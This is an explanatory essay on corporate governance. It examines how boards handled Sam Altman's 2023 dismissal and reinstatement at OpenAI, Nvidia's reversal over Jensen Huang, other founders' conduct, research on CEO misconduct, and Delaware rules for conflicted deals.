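The examples in Sutskever's documents and in notes that Amodei had kept are small, and Farrow and Marantz found no single piece of decisive evidence among them. Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people and told contradictory stories about who would appear in a livestream. Sutskever testified that Altman told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He argued that such conduct adds up, and that a company run this way is a bad place to build a safe, very powerful AI system. Some directors agreed. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports their view that Altman's job entrusted him with humanity's future, and that "he could not be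 trusted".

Much of the evidence was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham of Y Combinator disputes the New Yorker's account of that departure. In another section, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, thought of a safety review for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, Sutskever said he hadn't spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

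Sutskever had suggested people for the directors to interview, but he didn't know of any who were interviewed. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't approached the people in the memo himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He has not withdrawn his conclusions, but he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He has interests both for and against OpenAI, since he runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, but still owns a stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

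The outside directors also had complaints. In her first long account, in May 2024, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty, Fortune (2024) reported. She said, among other things, that he had failed to tell the board ChatGPT was coming out and had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. McCauley heard from an employee that Microsoft had launched an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety check, Farrow and Marantz reported. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. At the 2026 trial of Musk's suit, Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal and cited Altman's resistance to the board's oversight among the reasons, Fortune (2026) reported.

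The episode in India seems more serious than anything in the livestream category, because the directors depended on Altman to tell them when a safety procedure had failed. Even if he simply forgot, it was a major omission.

Altman has accepted some blame, but not the charge of dishonesty. In January 2025 he called the affair "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", and said it had taught him the value of a board with broad experience, according to Fast Company Middle East. He went further in April 2026, a few days after the New Yorker profile appeared and hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes him as saying he was "not proud of handling myself badly" in the conflict with the board, which had led to "a huge mess for the company". He also said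 being conflict-averse had caused great pain for him and for OpenAI.

Conflict aversion could explain much of what Sutskever called lying. A manager who hates disappointing people may tell two rivals what each wants to hear. This is a kinder reading of Altman's motives, but it doesn't help a board much, because such a manager is likely to reassure directors who ask whether there is bad news.

Part of Altman's conflict with the board was over Toner's seat. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Altman wanted her off the board. Mowshowitz alleges that Altman lied to try to get her removed. But the article also bothered Sutskever, who called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write and testified that at one point he had supported asking her to leave.

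### Why a lawful dismissal failed

The outside directors had the legal power to keep Altman out throughout the dispute. The board had four members after he and Brockman left it, so D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held a majority when Sutskever changed sides. They gave in because the company was about to lose almost all its employees.

Microsoft made the employees' threat to resign believable. Seven hundred people can't normally resign together, because most of them need a salary and few employers could hire them all. But the signatories wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. They could keep their colleagues and their boss, and probably much of their work, since Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's technology. Altman later thanked Microsoft's executives for being ready to welcome all of OpenAI's staff.

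The offer also weakened the argument that the directors could let OpenAI collapse for the sake of its mission. A nonprofit board can sometimes be right to close an organisation that has become dangerous, but here the same people would have gone on building the same systems under the same leader, inside a company with no nonprofit above it. Whatever the directors thought of Altman, that outcome was hard to describe as safer.

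The board's silence is the most convincing explanation for why almost everybody wanted to take up Microsoft's offer. The signatories complained that, despite many requests for specific facts, the directors had never provided "any written evidence". Employees had to choose between a chief executive most of them liked and an unexplained accusation from people few of them knew. If a few specific, well-supported examples had persuaded even a third of the staff to wait, the threat of mass resignation would have been much weaker.

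Mowshowitz may be too optimistic in thinking that the dismissal would have worked if the board had been open about its reasons from the start and had otherwise carried it out well. The directors' lawyer reportedly told them to say little, and publishing the screenshots would have exposed Murati, who had to work with Altman's allies. The board was also silent partly because it hadn't checked its evidence well enough to make it public. If the directors had released the memo that weekend, Altman's supporters would quickly have found the people Sutskever hadn't asked.

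The directors also had no successor who would defend the decision. They chose Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and knew about the dismissal in advance. She then led the effort to reinstate him, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a 2023 newsletter article. She may have decided that holding the company together mattered more than removing him. By Sunday the board needed a third chief executive in three days. It chose Shear, who had no history with the staff and wanted his own investigation into what had happened. By then, nobody with authority inside OpenAI was defending the board's decision. Sutskever could have done so, but he testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

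Employees with shares to sell also had a financial reason to want Altman reinstated quickly. OpenAI's staff were about to sell some of their shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead once Altman was back. This doesn't show that employees signed the letter for the money. The letter doesn't mention the sale, some signatories surely believed all of it, and Sutskever, who held equity, testified that he wasn't worried about losing it. But having savings at stake in a decision usually makes it harder to judge well. Social pressure mattered too, since a missing name would have stood out once 600 colleagues had signed.

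The board's silence and its lack of a committed successor were mistakes that it could have avoided with better preparation. The share sale probably strengthened a revolt that would have happened without it. Microsoft's offer seems to have been decisive, because it meant the directors could not stand by their decision without losing the company.

### The case for the letter

Many people at OpenAI thought the letter's criticism of the dismissal was fair, and much of what has come out since supports them. The signatories objected mainly to how the board had acted. Sutskever, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, later conceded that the process had been rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. The law firm that reviewed the dismissal found that the directors hadn't made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

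The staff also knew things the directors didn't, because they worked with Altman. Sutskever saw McCauley, one of the directors, at the office about as often as there were board meetings. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, isn't simply a loyalist, since he has publicly criticised some of the company's legal tactics. After Sutskever's testimony came out, Achiam wrote that people were too ready to believe extreme things about Altman, and that history would show him to be "no more flawed than anyone". Mowshowitz, who quotes Achiam, disagrees about the lying but still rates Altman well above a generic replacement as head of OpenAI.

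This defence is stronger on the board's competence than on Altman's honesty. Employees who hadn't seen the memo couldn't know whether he had misled the directors, and those who rarely dealt with him had no way to find out. They could reasonably conclude that the board had failed to justify itself. But they demanded that Altman return at once and the directors leave, which would settle the question of his conduct before anyone had looked into it.

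In Bovens's terms, the board passed judgement and imposed a consequence without first obtaining an explanation, and the staff then got the consequence reversed, also without obtaining an explanation.

### The WilmerHale review

The investigation that Altman accepted was supposed to fill this gap. Taylor and Summers formed the special committee that oversaw it. After interviewing several law firms, they hired WilmerHale, a large American firm, on 8 December 2023, and its partners Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the work. Both committee members owed their seats to the deal that had brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to leave would have reopened the crisis they had just helped to end. This doesn't show that they were biased, but their independence was easier to question than that of a committee formed before the dispute.

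Over three months, the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with the former directors, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review. They found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board had led to the dismissal, and that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. They also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or what it had told investors and customers. They concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

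That last phrase does not mean the board was wrong to dismiss Altman, because conduct hardly ever obliges a board to dismiss its chief executive, and a board may replace one who has done nothing wrong. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that the review found the directors should not have fired him, which goes further than WilmerHale's wording. It also notes a larger omission, that OpenAI never explained what had caused the loss of trust. The directors may have honestly believed that Altman had misled them, but OpenAI's summary does not state whether he had.

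The finding about safety seems to conflict with Toner's complaint that Altman gave the board wrong information about safety processes. Both could be true if the directors worried less about any particular model than about whether they could believe what he told them. But someone who read only the summary would not guess that safety was a factor.

On a call with reporters, Taylor said the old board had acted in good faith and hadn't foreseen the instability that followed. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) said the lawyers had submitted a report, which OpenAI had chosen not to publish. Two years later the New Yorker reported that there was no written report, only oral briefings. OpenAI's summary is consistent with this, since it says WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times and never refers to a document. Altman told the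 magazine he believed every director who joined after his return had received the briefings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors thought doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary.

Mowshowitz considers the review mostly fake. Based on his reading of the profile, he thinks the review looked narrowly for possible crimes and ignored the wider pattern that had worried the old board. OpenAI, by contrast, says in its summary that the lawyers had the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and that they evaluated the management problems people had raised with the old board as well as others they found themselves.

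The two committee members defended the review when Toner went public in 2024. *Helen Toner Speaks*, a post on LessWrong, quotes their reply, in which they regretted that she was going back over issues the review had "thoroughly examined" and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". They also pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for eight months, so its launch may not have looked like something a board needed to hear about. Sutskever, who had little reason to protect them, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

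A board may also have ordinary reasons to avoid a written report. Lawyers often brief boards orally because an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to obtain a document, and Musk had sued OpenAI a week before the review ended. Witnesses may also speak more freely if they don't expect to read their words later. The review cleared the former directors of bad faith and endorsed the accuracy of their statement, which a whitewash probably would not have done.

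The lack of a report is a serious flaw. A director who joined in 2025 and wanted to know what the lawyers had learned about Altman would have had to rely on other people's memories. OpenAI could have kept a full report confidential and still let later directors read it.

The new board closed the matter once the review was complete. It declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, returned Altman to the board, and added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. It also strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, adopted new governance guidelines and set up an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors. The hotline might have brought the old board better evidence than one executive's screenshots, but none of these changes made it easier to act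 on such evidence against Altman. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (April 2026) saw little chance of another dramatic dismissal and described a board under which the company faces more pressure to produce returns for investors.

### When a board could use its power

A board in OpenAI's position would need evidence that would hold up if published. Someone who doesn't report to the chief executive would have to interview the people involved, and the board would have to get the chief executive's answer before voting. As Sutskever foresaw, a popular leader who learns of an inquiry can organise against it. But Altman organised successfully after the vote anyway, so secrecy delayed him by only a day or so and left the directors unable to say that they had heard him out.

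The outside directors could also have stopped short of dismissal by filling the vacant seats, replacing Brockman as chair with an outsider, or requiring the people running safety reviews to report directly to them. Any of these would have tested whether Altman would accept oversight. If he had openly resisted, staff and investors would have had a specific dispute they could understand, instead of a general complaint about his candour. But the board of six was divided and included Altman and Brockman, so the outside directors needed Sutskever's vote for these measures too.

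If dismissal is still necessary, the successor has to know the reasons, agree with them and be willing to repeat them to the staff. The board should also be able to promise on the first day that salaries, share sales and research budgets will go ahead. OpenAI's directors couldn't have guaranteed that Thrive would buy the shares, but they could have spoken to Thrive before the announcement and given Microsoft more than a minute's notice.

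The hardest problem is an investor that can hire the whole staff. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and main supplier of computing power, and it could offer jobs to OpenAI's employees. A contract that barred a backer from recruiting the whole workforce for some months after a change of leadership would help, although California's courts are hostile to limits on where people work and might not enforce it. Amazon and Google are in a similar position at Anthropic. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, either company could offer his staff jobs within days.

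## How boards respond to a leader's private conduct

OpenAI's directors accused Altman of a lack of candour, which is hard to define and even harder to prove. When a board learns of an affair, drug use or harassment, it usually has a written rule to apply, so directors can establish fairly easily whether the leader broke it. They must still decide how much the breach matters, and a founder's value to the company strongly influences that decision.

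### Codes of conduct and who enforces them

Nasdaq requires each listed company to have a code of conduct that covers its directors, executives and staff. If the board exempts an executive from part of the code, the company must disclose the exemption within four business days. Private companies such as Thinking Machines Lab don't have to follow these rules.

Company codes usually allow romantic relationships between colleagues but require a manager to disclose one with a subordinate, so that somebody else can decide the subordinate's pay and promotion. Some ban relationships within a chain of command, which for a chief executive includes the whole company. Conflict-of-interest rules require employees to report a relationship with someone at a customer or supplier and to stay out of decisions that affect the other person's business.

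These rules work badly for chief executives because the people who enforce them report to the chief executive. A human resources manager who hears that the chief executive is having an affair with a colleague risks her job if she raises it. Many companies therefore have hotlines that send complaints about executives straight to a board committee, but directors still often first hear of a problem from a journalist.

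After a complaint or a press report, the board normally sets up a committee of directors with no close ties to the accused executive, and the committee hires an outside law firm. The lawyers read messages and interview witnesses, including the executive. The directors may then do nothing, issue a warning, cut the executive's pay, remove him as chair, or dismiss him. Often he resigns first, which avoids a dispute over whether the board had grounds to act. Resigning also lets the company say very little, because American securities rules require it to report a chief executive's departure within four business days but not to explain it.

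### What "cause" means

A board can dismiss an executive with or without "cause", but the distinction determines how much the dismissal will cost. The executive's contract defines the term, which typically covers a serious criminal conviction, fraud, deliberate misconduct that harms the company, and major breaches of company policy. An executive dismissed for cause usually loses severance pay and any unvested shares. Executives' lawyers negotiate narrow definitions, so conduct that clearly breaks the company's code may still not count as cause.

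In November 2019 McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a consensual relationship with an employee. The board treated the dismissal as without cause, and he left with a package worth tens of millions of dollars. The company later found evidence on its servers of relationships with three other employees, and sued him for lying to its investigators. In 2021 he apologised and returned cash and shares worth about $105 million.

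A founder has much less to fear from such a clause because most of his wealth is in shares he already owns. According to Nvidia's recent proxy statements, the company can dismiss its executives at any time and has no severance agreements with them. Huang would have kept a stake worth more than $100 billion however the board described his departure. The only serious penalty a board can impose on such a founder is removing him from his job.

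### The reports about Huang and his resignation

On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The woman, Alice Huang, is not related to him and had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that bought Nvidia's chips. The two had met several times, according to *Suspected Chinese intelligence asset gained access to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (Revell, 2026). Nvidia initially denied the report (ABC News, *Nvidia denies report that its CEO was allegedly targeted*, 2026). China has denied the allegations against her, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

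On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia (2026) announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate. The board said it had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets. The same day, Huang (2026) wrote to staff in *A Message to Our Company*, apologising for being unfaithful to his wife and promising to cooperate. Two days later, Nvidia named the investigators as Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

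They had barely started when Huang left. On 11 November the Wall Street Journal reported that the board was preparing to oust him, according to *Jensen Huang* (2026), a running summary of the case in the newsletter America 2.0. The board accepted his resignation the same day, and Nvidia's announcement thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions" without giving a reason for his departure. The summary rated the spying claim as only alleged, because it rested on anonymous officials and prosecutors had charged nobody.

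*Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harvey Jones, the new chair, opened Nvidia's quarterly call with investors on 17 November by saying that Huang had voluntarily resigned "after disclosure of personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". Jones added that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang and had hired a search firm to find a successor. He refused to take questions on the subject, and none of the eight analysts who spoke pressed him.

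AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026) described Jones's statement as a forceful response to the campaign to bring Huang back. Earlier that day, Huang had written on X that he "would be honored" to return and that he owned his mistakes completely.

### The reinstatement

Six days after Jones's statement, the directors voted unanimously to take Huang back. Nvidia said they were satisfied with his candour and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident his return posed no risk to national security. Jones stayed on as chair, and the committee's investigation would continue.

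President Trump said he had "convinced" the board, Nolan reported. Huang told employees the next day that this was untrue, according to CNA's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he violated code of conduct, source says* (2026). Neither man is a neutral witness, since Trump likes to take credit for business decisions and Huang benefits if people believe his directors decided for themselves. The board's statement confirms only that the government's view affected its decision.

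At the same meeting, Huang said he had broken parts of the company's code of conduct and made "some terrible mistakes", according to a person quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang said he violated code of conduct, source says* (2026). He had helped write that code, according to Outlook India's *Jensen Huang, Nvidia Code Of Conduct And CEO's Apology Explained* (2026). So by late November nobody disputed that he had broken the rules, and the argument was about the penalty.

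Shareholders welcomed Jensen Huang's return. Nvidia's share price was up by about a third at midday on 23 November, and the company's value rose by nearly $1 trillion that day. Fried (2026) writes in *Nvidia’s board was right to bring back Jensen Huang* that no company had ever gained as much in a day, and estimates that Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion between the eve of the first report and Huang's departure.

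These figures don't quite measure what Huang is worth to Nvidia. If a one-third gain added nearly $1 trillion, the company was worth about $3 trillion beforehand, half its October peak of almost $6 trillion. His return therefore reversed only part of the fall, and fears of an AI bubble probably account for much of the rest. Some of the jump may also have been relief that government action against Nvidia had become less likely, because shareholders learned that morning that the president considered Huang no threat.

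### The argument over the board's reversal

Most of the governance experts reporters interviewed were harshly critical. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins said in Huamani and Chan's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) that shareholders should demand a new board. Peter Cohan of Babson College thought Huang had now learned he could do anything he wanted. Daniel Kinderman of the University of Delaware called it "crony capitalism" for a president to tell directors what to do. Another expert accused the directors of a "lack of courage", according to CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026).

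Some critics blamed the directors' long service. Jones and two others joined the board in 1993, the year Nvidia was founded, and a fourth joined in 1997. The lead independent director, Stephen Neal, is chairman emeritus of Cooley, Nvidia's longtime law firm. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School told Huamani and Chan that directors stop being independent after about eight years. None of the directors commented.

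The board changed its mind within a week, and outside pressure seems to explain this better than loyalty to an old friend. The same directors had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation, and the chair, who had known him for more than thirty years, had ruled out his return on a public call.

Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, is the board's most forceful defender. He argues that directors serve shareholders, and that it makes little sense to destroy $1 trillion of their wealth because a chief executive had consensual affairs and tried to hide them. He believes the directors' real reason for letting Huang go was fear that Washington would pursue the company, and perhaps them personally, for endangering national security, and that Trump's assurances removed that fear. Fried takes the speed of the reinstatement as strong evidence for this, since the facts about the affairs and the concealment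 had not changed.

He may be right about the directors' motives, but they would have reversed about as quickly if they had given in to the president, technology executives or the falling share price. Their new information was also limited. The board had learned what Trump thought, which mattered a great deal to a company worried about government retaliation, but not whether Alice Huang was a spy. Officials at the White House, the FBI and the CIA were still debating that three days after the reinstatement, according to AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026).

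Fried expects the internal investigation to end in a reprimand and a pay cut, and thinks these would hold Huang accountable without hurting shareholders. A pay cut would hardly affect him. If he still owned about 3.5% of Nvidia, the rise on 23 November alone added nearly $35 billion to the value of his stake, almost 700 times the roughly $50 million Nvidia reported as his pay for its 2025 financial year.

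More seriously, the board reinstated Huang before its investigators had finished. It said its own conversations with him had satisfied it that he was candid, but the committee was still collecting the evidence that would show whether he had been. If the investigators find that he misled the board, the committee will have to tell the directors that they were wrong to reinstate him, in a unanimous vote that included the committee's own members. OpenAI's review of Altman had a similar weakness.

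### What Huang told Congress

Some of the missing facts came out in Washington instead. In a long private interview with two House committees on 1 December, Huang insisted that he had done nothing wrong and that Nvidia had obeyed export laws, according to AFP's *Nvidia's Huang insists he did nothing wrong in high-stakes Congress testimony* (2026). In his opening statement, published in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026), he denied sharing confidential information with Alice Huang. He also disputes that she was a Chinese asset. He confirmed that he had held an active security clearance during the relationship, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang gives new details of Alice Huang affair* (2026).

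Boards can treat a leader's private relationship as a breach of company policy even when it was consensual. In June 2018, Intel's board accepted the resignation of its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, after learning that he had had a consensual relationship with an employee. Intel said an investigation had confirmed that the relationship violated its non-fraternization policy, which applied to all managers.

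The dates show the conflict of interest more clearly than the spying allegation does. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China (Bond and Javaid, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after learning that the company didn't want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres. The affair therefore overlapped with Nvidia's decisions about whether to trust and supply a company where Alice Huang was or had been an executive. The directors needed to know so that somebody else could handle the account, even if she had no connection to any government and Jensen Huang told her nothing.

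Boards can reasonably ignore most affairs, but Huang's two raised almost every concern that would justify a board's interest. One involved a customer under investigation, the other a colleague over whom he had authority, and he kept both from the directors. The relationship with the colleague has received far less attention than the possible espionage, though it is a more common kind of misconduct and Huang has admitted it. Fried mentions reports that the woman worked directly under Huang. Even when such a relationship is consensual, other employees may wonder whether the subordinate owes her position to it, and she may find it hard to end.

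Bond and Javaid reported that senators from both parties were unsatisfied, and that some called for subpoenas to make Nvidia's directors testify about what they knew and when. So far the public has learned more about the affairs from one hearing than from anything the board has published.

### Zoph's dismissal from Thinking Machines

Barret Zoph co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati and was its chief technology officer. On 14 January 2026 Murati announced on X that the company had parted ways with him. About an hour later Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph was returning to OpenAI. Two colleagues, including co-founder Luke Metz, went with him.

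The two sides disagree about why Zoph left. Wired reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that Thinking Machines had dismissed him for alleged serious misconduct. According to the report, Murati had confronted him the previous summer about a relationship with another employee. One source also alleged that he had shared confidential information with competitors, a claim Wired could not verify. Simo told OpenAI's staff that two days before his dismissal, Zoph had told Murati he was considering leaving. She also said that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about him.

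Zoph told the Wall Street Journal that Thinking Machines dismissed him only after it learned he had decided to leave. He said the company had never cited his performance or any unethical conduct as the reason, and that any suggestion otherwise was false and defamatory.

Both accounts could be partly true. If Murati knew about the relationship in the summer, she let him stay for about half a year, so she can't have thought it was enough by itself to dismiss him. His plan to join a competitor may have made her less willing to overlook it. A company losing a senior person has a motive to call the departure a dismissal, and the person has a motive to say he was leaving anyway. Thinking Machines has published no findings, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

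The case shows that being a founder does little to protect someone who doesn't control the company. If Murati holds the board votes that press reports describe, the other directors could not have dismissed her over the same conduct.

### Reports of drug use by Musk

In January 2024, Emily Glazer and Kirsten Grind reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Elon Musk Has Used Illegal Drugs, Worrying Leaders at Tesla and SpaceX* that people who knew Musk had seen him use drugs including LSD, cocaine and ecstasy, or had been told that he did. Executives and directors at his companies worried about the effect on his health and the businesses. Tesla director Linda Johnson Rice was reportedly so frustrated by his behaviour, including possible drug use, that she chose not to stand for re-election in 2019.

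Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, replied that SpaceX drug-tests Musk regularly and at random, and that he had never failed a test. Musk wrote that after he smoked marijuana on a podcast in 2018, he agreed to three years of random testing at NASA's request, and that the tests found no trace of drugs or alcohol.

The New York Times reported in May 2025 that Elon Musk had used ketamine often during the 2024 election campaign, as well as ecstasy and psychedelic mushrooms, and that he had received advance warning of some drug tests. Musk said the newspaper was lying. He said he had tried prescription ketamine a few years earlier for "dark mental holes" and had not taken it since. In June he posted a negative drug test result.

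A negative test is better evidence than an anonymous recollection, but only for the substances and period it covers. The standard panel for American federal workplaces does not include ketamine, LSD or psilocybin, the active ingredient in psychedelic mushrooms. The value of SpaceX's results therefore depends on which drugs its tests covered and whether Musk knew the test dates in advance. An independent committee could find out both without publishing any medical details.

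Neither Tesla nor SpaceX announced such an inquiry after the reports. The Journal reported in February 2024 that the two boards had not investigated the alleged drug use or recorded their concerns in minutes, which might become public. It also described close social and financial ties between Musk and several directors. Directors may have considered the tests sufficient, or they may have raised the subject with him privately. But keeping concerns out of the minutes has the same drawback as OpenAI's oral briefings, and it makes sense mainly for a board that doesn't expect to act.

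Musk's directors have done very little in public compared with Nvidia's. One difference is that Huang admitted to affairs, while Musk denies using illegal drugs, so a board would first have to establish the facts. Another is that Musk can replace SpaceX's directors. NASA, whose contracts SpaceX wanted, made him accept regular drug testing, which no director is known to have done.

### The civil suit against Altman

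Altman's sister sued him in federal court in Missouri in January 2025, alleging that he had abused her when she was a child. He and other family members deny the allegations, calling them "entirely untrue". On 20 October 2026 the judge dismissed the case because Altman's sister had refused a court-ordered medical examination, missed other obligations and failed to pursue her claim, according to the order quoted by Osborne-Crowley (2026) in *Altman v Altman*. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true, and the sister's lawyer has since filed an affidavit with the court. A company's board is badly placed to settle such a dispute. The alleged events predate OpenAI by many years, its directors can't compel relatives to testify, and no company records could help them. The directors can still make sure that Altman keeps them informed about the case and does not use the company's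 staff or money to fight it.

### What studies of executive misconduct have found

*We Studied 38 Incidents of CEO Bad Behavior and Measured Their Consequences* (2016), by David Larcker and Brian Tayan of Stanford, covers widely reported incidents from 2000 to 2015. In 13 of them, the chief executive had allegedly lied to the board or shareholders about a personal matter such as a drink-driving offence or a false qualification. Eight involved a sexual relationship with a subordinate, contractor or consultant. The rest concerned questionable use of company money, abusive behaviour or offensive public remarks. Boards dismissed the chief executive in 22 of the 38 cases. On average, the press was still mentioning the incident almost five years later.

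That rate can't be applied to misconduct in general, because Larcker and Tayan chose incidents that attracted a lot of press coverage, which leaves out problems that boards dealt with quietly. Still, it suggests that a chief executive has a fair chance of keeping the job after misconduct, even when it is heavily publicized.

Accusations of personal misconduct against executives seem to harm their companies. Brandon Cline, Ralph Walkling and Adam Yore examined accusations of affairs, substance abuse, violence and dishonesty in *The Consequences of Managerial Indiscretions* (2018). Companies whose executives faced such accusations lost market value, earned lower operating margins and lost business partners. They were also more likely to face unrelated shareholder lawsuits and federal investigations. Chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs or take pay cuts, and directors received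 fewer votes when they stood for re-election.

The accusations may not have caused all of this. Cline, Walkling and Yore found that such incidents were more common at badly governed companies, which would probably have had more lawsuits and investigations anyway. Even so, the link gives a board reason to check the accounts after a personal scandal.

In 2015, hackers published the customer records of a dating website for married people. John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Gonzalo Maturana searched them for executives, police officers and financial advisers. In *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (2019), they reported that companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used the site were more than twice as likely to engage in corporate misconduct. This is some evidence that affairs can tell a board something about how a person will behave at work. But the risk of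 misconduct is still small when doubled, and people who sign up for such a site have planned their deception in a way that others who have affairs may not have. The finding would justify a closer look at an executive's work, but it would be a poor reason to dismiss anyone.

Boards have become more willing to act. Strategy&, the consulting arm of PwC, tracks chief executives at the world's 2,500 largest listed companies. In 2018, 39% of those forced out left because of ethical lapses and 35% because of poor financial performance, the first time in the study that ethical lapses were the leading cause. The category is broad, however, and includes fraud, bribery and environmental disasters as well as personal misconduct, whether by the chief executive or by employees.

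### Whether founders get more lenient treatment

None of these studies compares founders with hired chief executives who did the same thing, so the evidence is indirect. Warren Boeker's *Power and Managerial Dismissal* (1992) examined semiconductor companies and found that when performance was poor, powerful chief executives tended to keep their jobs while the managers below them lost theirs. Boeker studied poor performance rather than misconduct, but a board that does not dismiss a powerful leader for losing money seems unlikely to dismiss one for private conduct such as an affair.

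Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, resigned in June 2018 after the company learned of his past consensual relationship with an employee, which broke its rules for managers. Krzanich had worked at Intel for decades but hadn't founded it, and he did not come back.

The difference can't all be because Huang is a founder. Intel had been struggling with its manufacturing, while Nvidia had become the most valuable listed company in the world under Huang. A hired chief executive with his record might have received the same treatment. Founders are more likely to be in that position because investors, customers and employees often regard the company as inseparable from the person who started it.

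Fried's argument is uncomfortable as a general rule. If directors should weigh only the effect on shareholders, they should tolerate more rule-breaking from a more valuable leader, and the most valuable leaders run the companies whose failures would do the most damage. Staff would also notice that the code applied to everyone except the leader. But a board that dismissed every founder who broke a rule would often harm thousands of innocent employees and shareholders.

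Boards would have an easier choice if they prepared penalties short of dismissal that a rich founder would notice. Nvidia has taken some steps in this direction. Huang now answers to a board with its own chair, and the new compliance chief will report to a committee of directors instead of to him. The board could also bar him from decisions about any customer he has had a personal relationship with, move the senior executive out of his line of authority if she still reports to him, and publish the investigators' main findings. It could warn him in writing that he will lose his job if he hides another conflict of interest. That warning would be credible only if the directors had a successor ready, which they didn't in November.

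## Leaders' outside investments and deals with their own companies

Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive gave him a possible reason to favour one customer. A leader who owns part of a customer or supplier has the same conflict of interest, but directors can measure it. A related-party transaction is a deal between a company and one of its directors, officers or major owners, or a business in which that person has an interest. Many are harmless. Nvidia's proxy statements disclose what it pays Huang's two children, who both work there, and Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon and Google, which own large stakes in it. Deals are worrying when a leader would personally gain if the company overpaid.

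### How a company should handle a conflicted deal

The leader first tells the board what he owns, roughly what it is worth and how the deal would change that. He then leaves the decision to directors with no stake in the deal, who negotiate it or supervise the people who do, and who must be free to refuse it. For a large deal, the company may also ask the shareholders other than the leader to vote. If somebody sues anyway, a judge may examine whether the deal was fair.

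Recusal means stepping out of a decision in which one has a personal interest, and companies interpret it more loosely than any other safeguard. A chief executive who stays away from the final vote may already have suggested the deal and praised the other company to staff who still depend on him for promotion.

Delaware judges apply one of two tests. By default, they use the lenient one, the business judgment rule, and defer to informed directors who have no personal stake. Under the stricter "entire fairness" test, the defendants usually have to prove that both the bargaining and the price were fair, which is expensive and may not succeed.

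Until 2025, Delaware courts generally used the stricter test for any deal that gave a controlling shareholder a benefit the others didn't share, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025). A company could return to the lenient test only by using both a special committee of disinterested directors with full power to negotiate and a vote of the other shareholders. Since March 2025, either protection has been enough for most deals, but a controller who wants to buy out all the other shareholders still needs both.

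The amendments also cover directors and officers who don't control the company. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, describes three main ways to clear their conflicts. Fully informed, disinterested directors can approve the deal, disinterested shareholders can approve it, or the defendants can show that it was fair. A deal that meets the conditions is now safe from damages and court orders to undo it. A committee that approves a deal needs at least two disinterested directors, who must act "in good faith and without gross negligence", according to Mondaq's *Delaware Amends DGCL Section 144 to Add Safe Harbors*.

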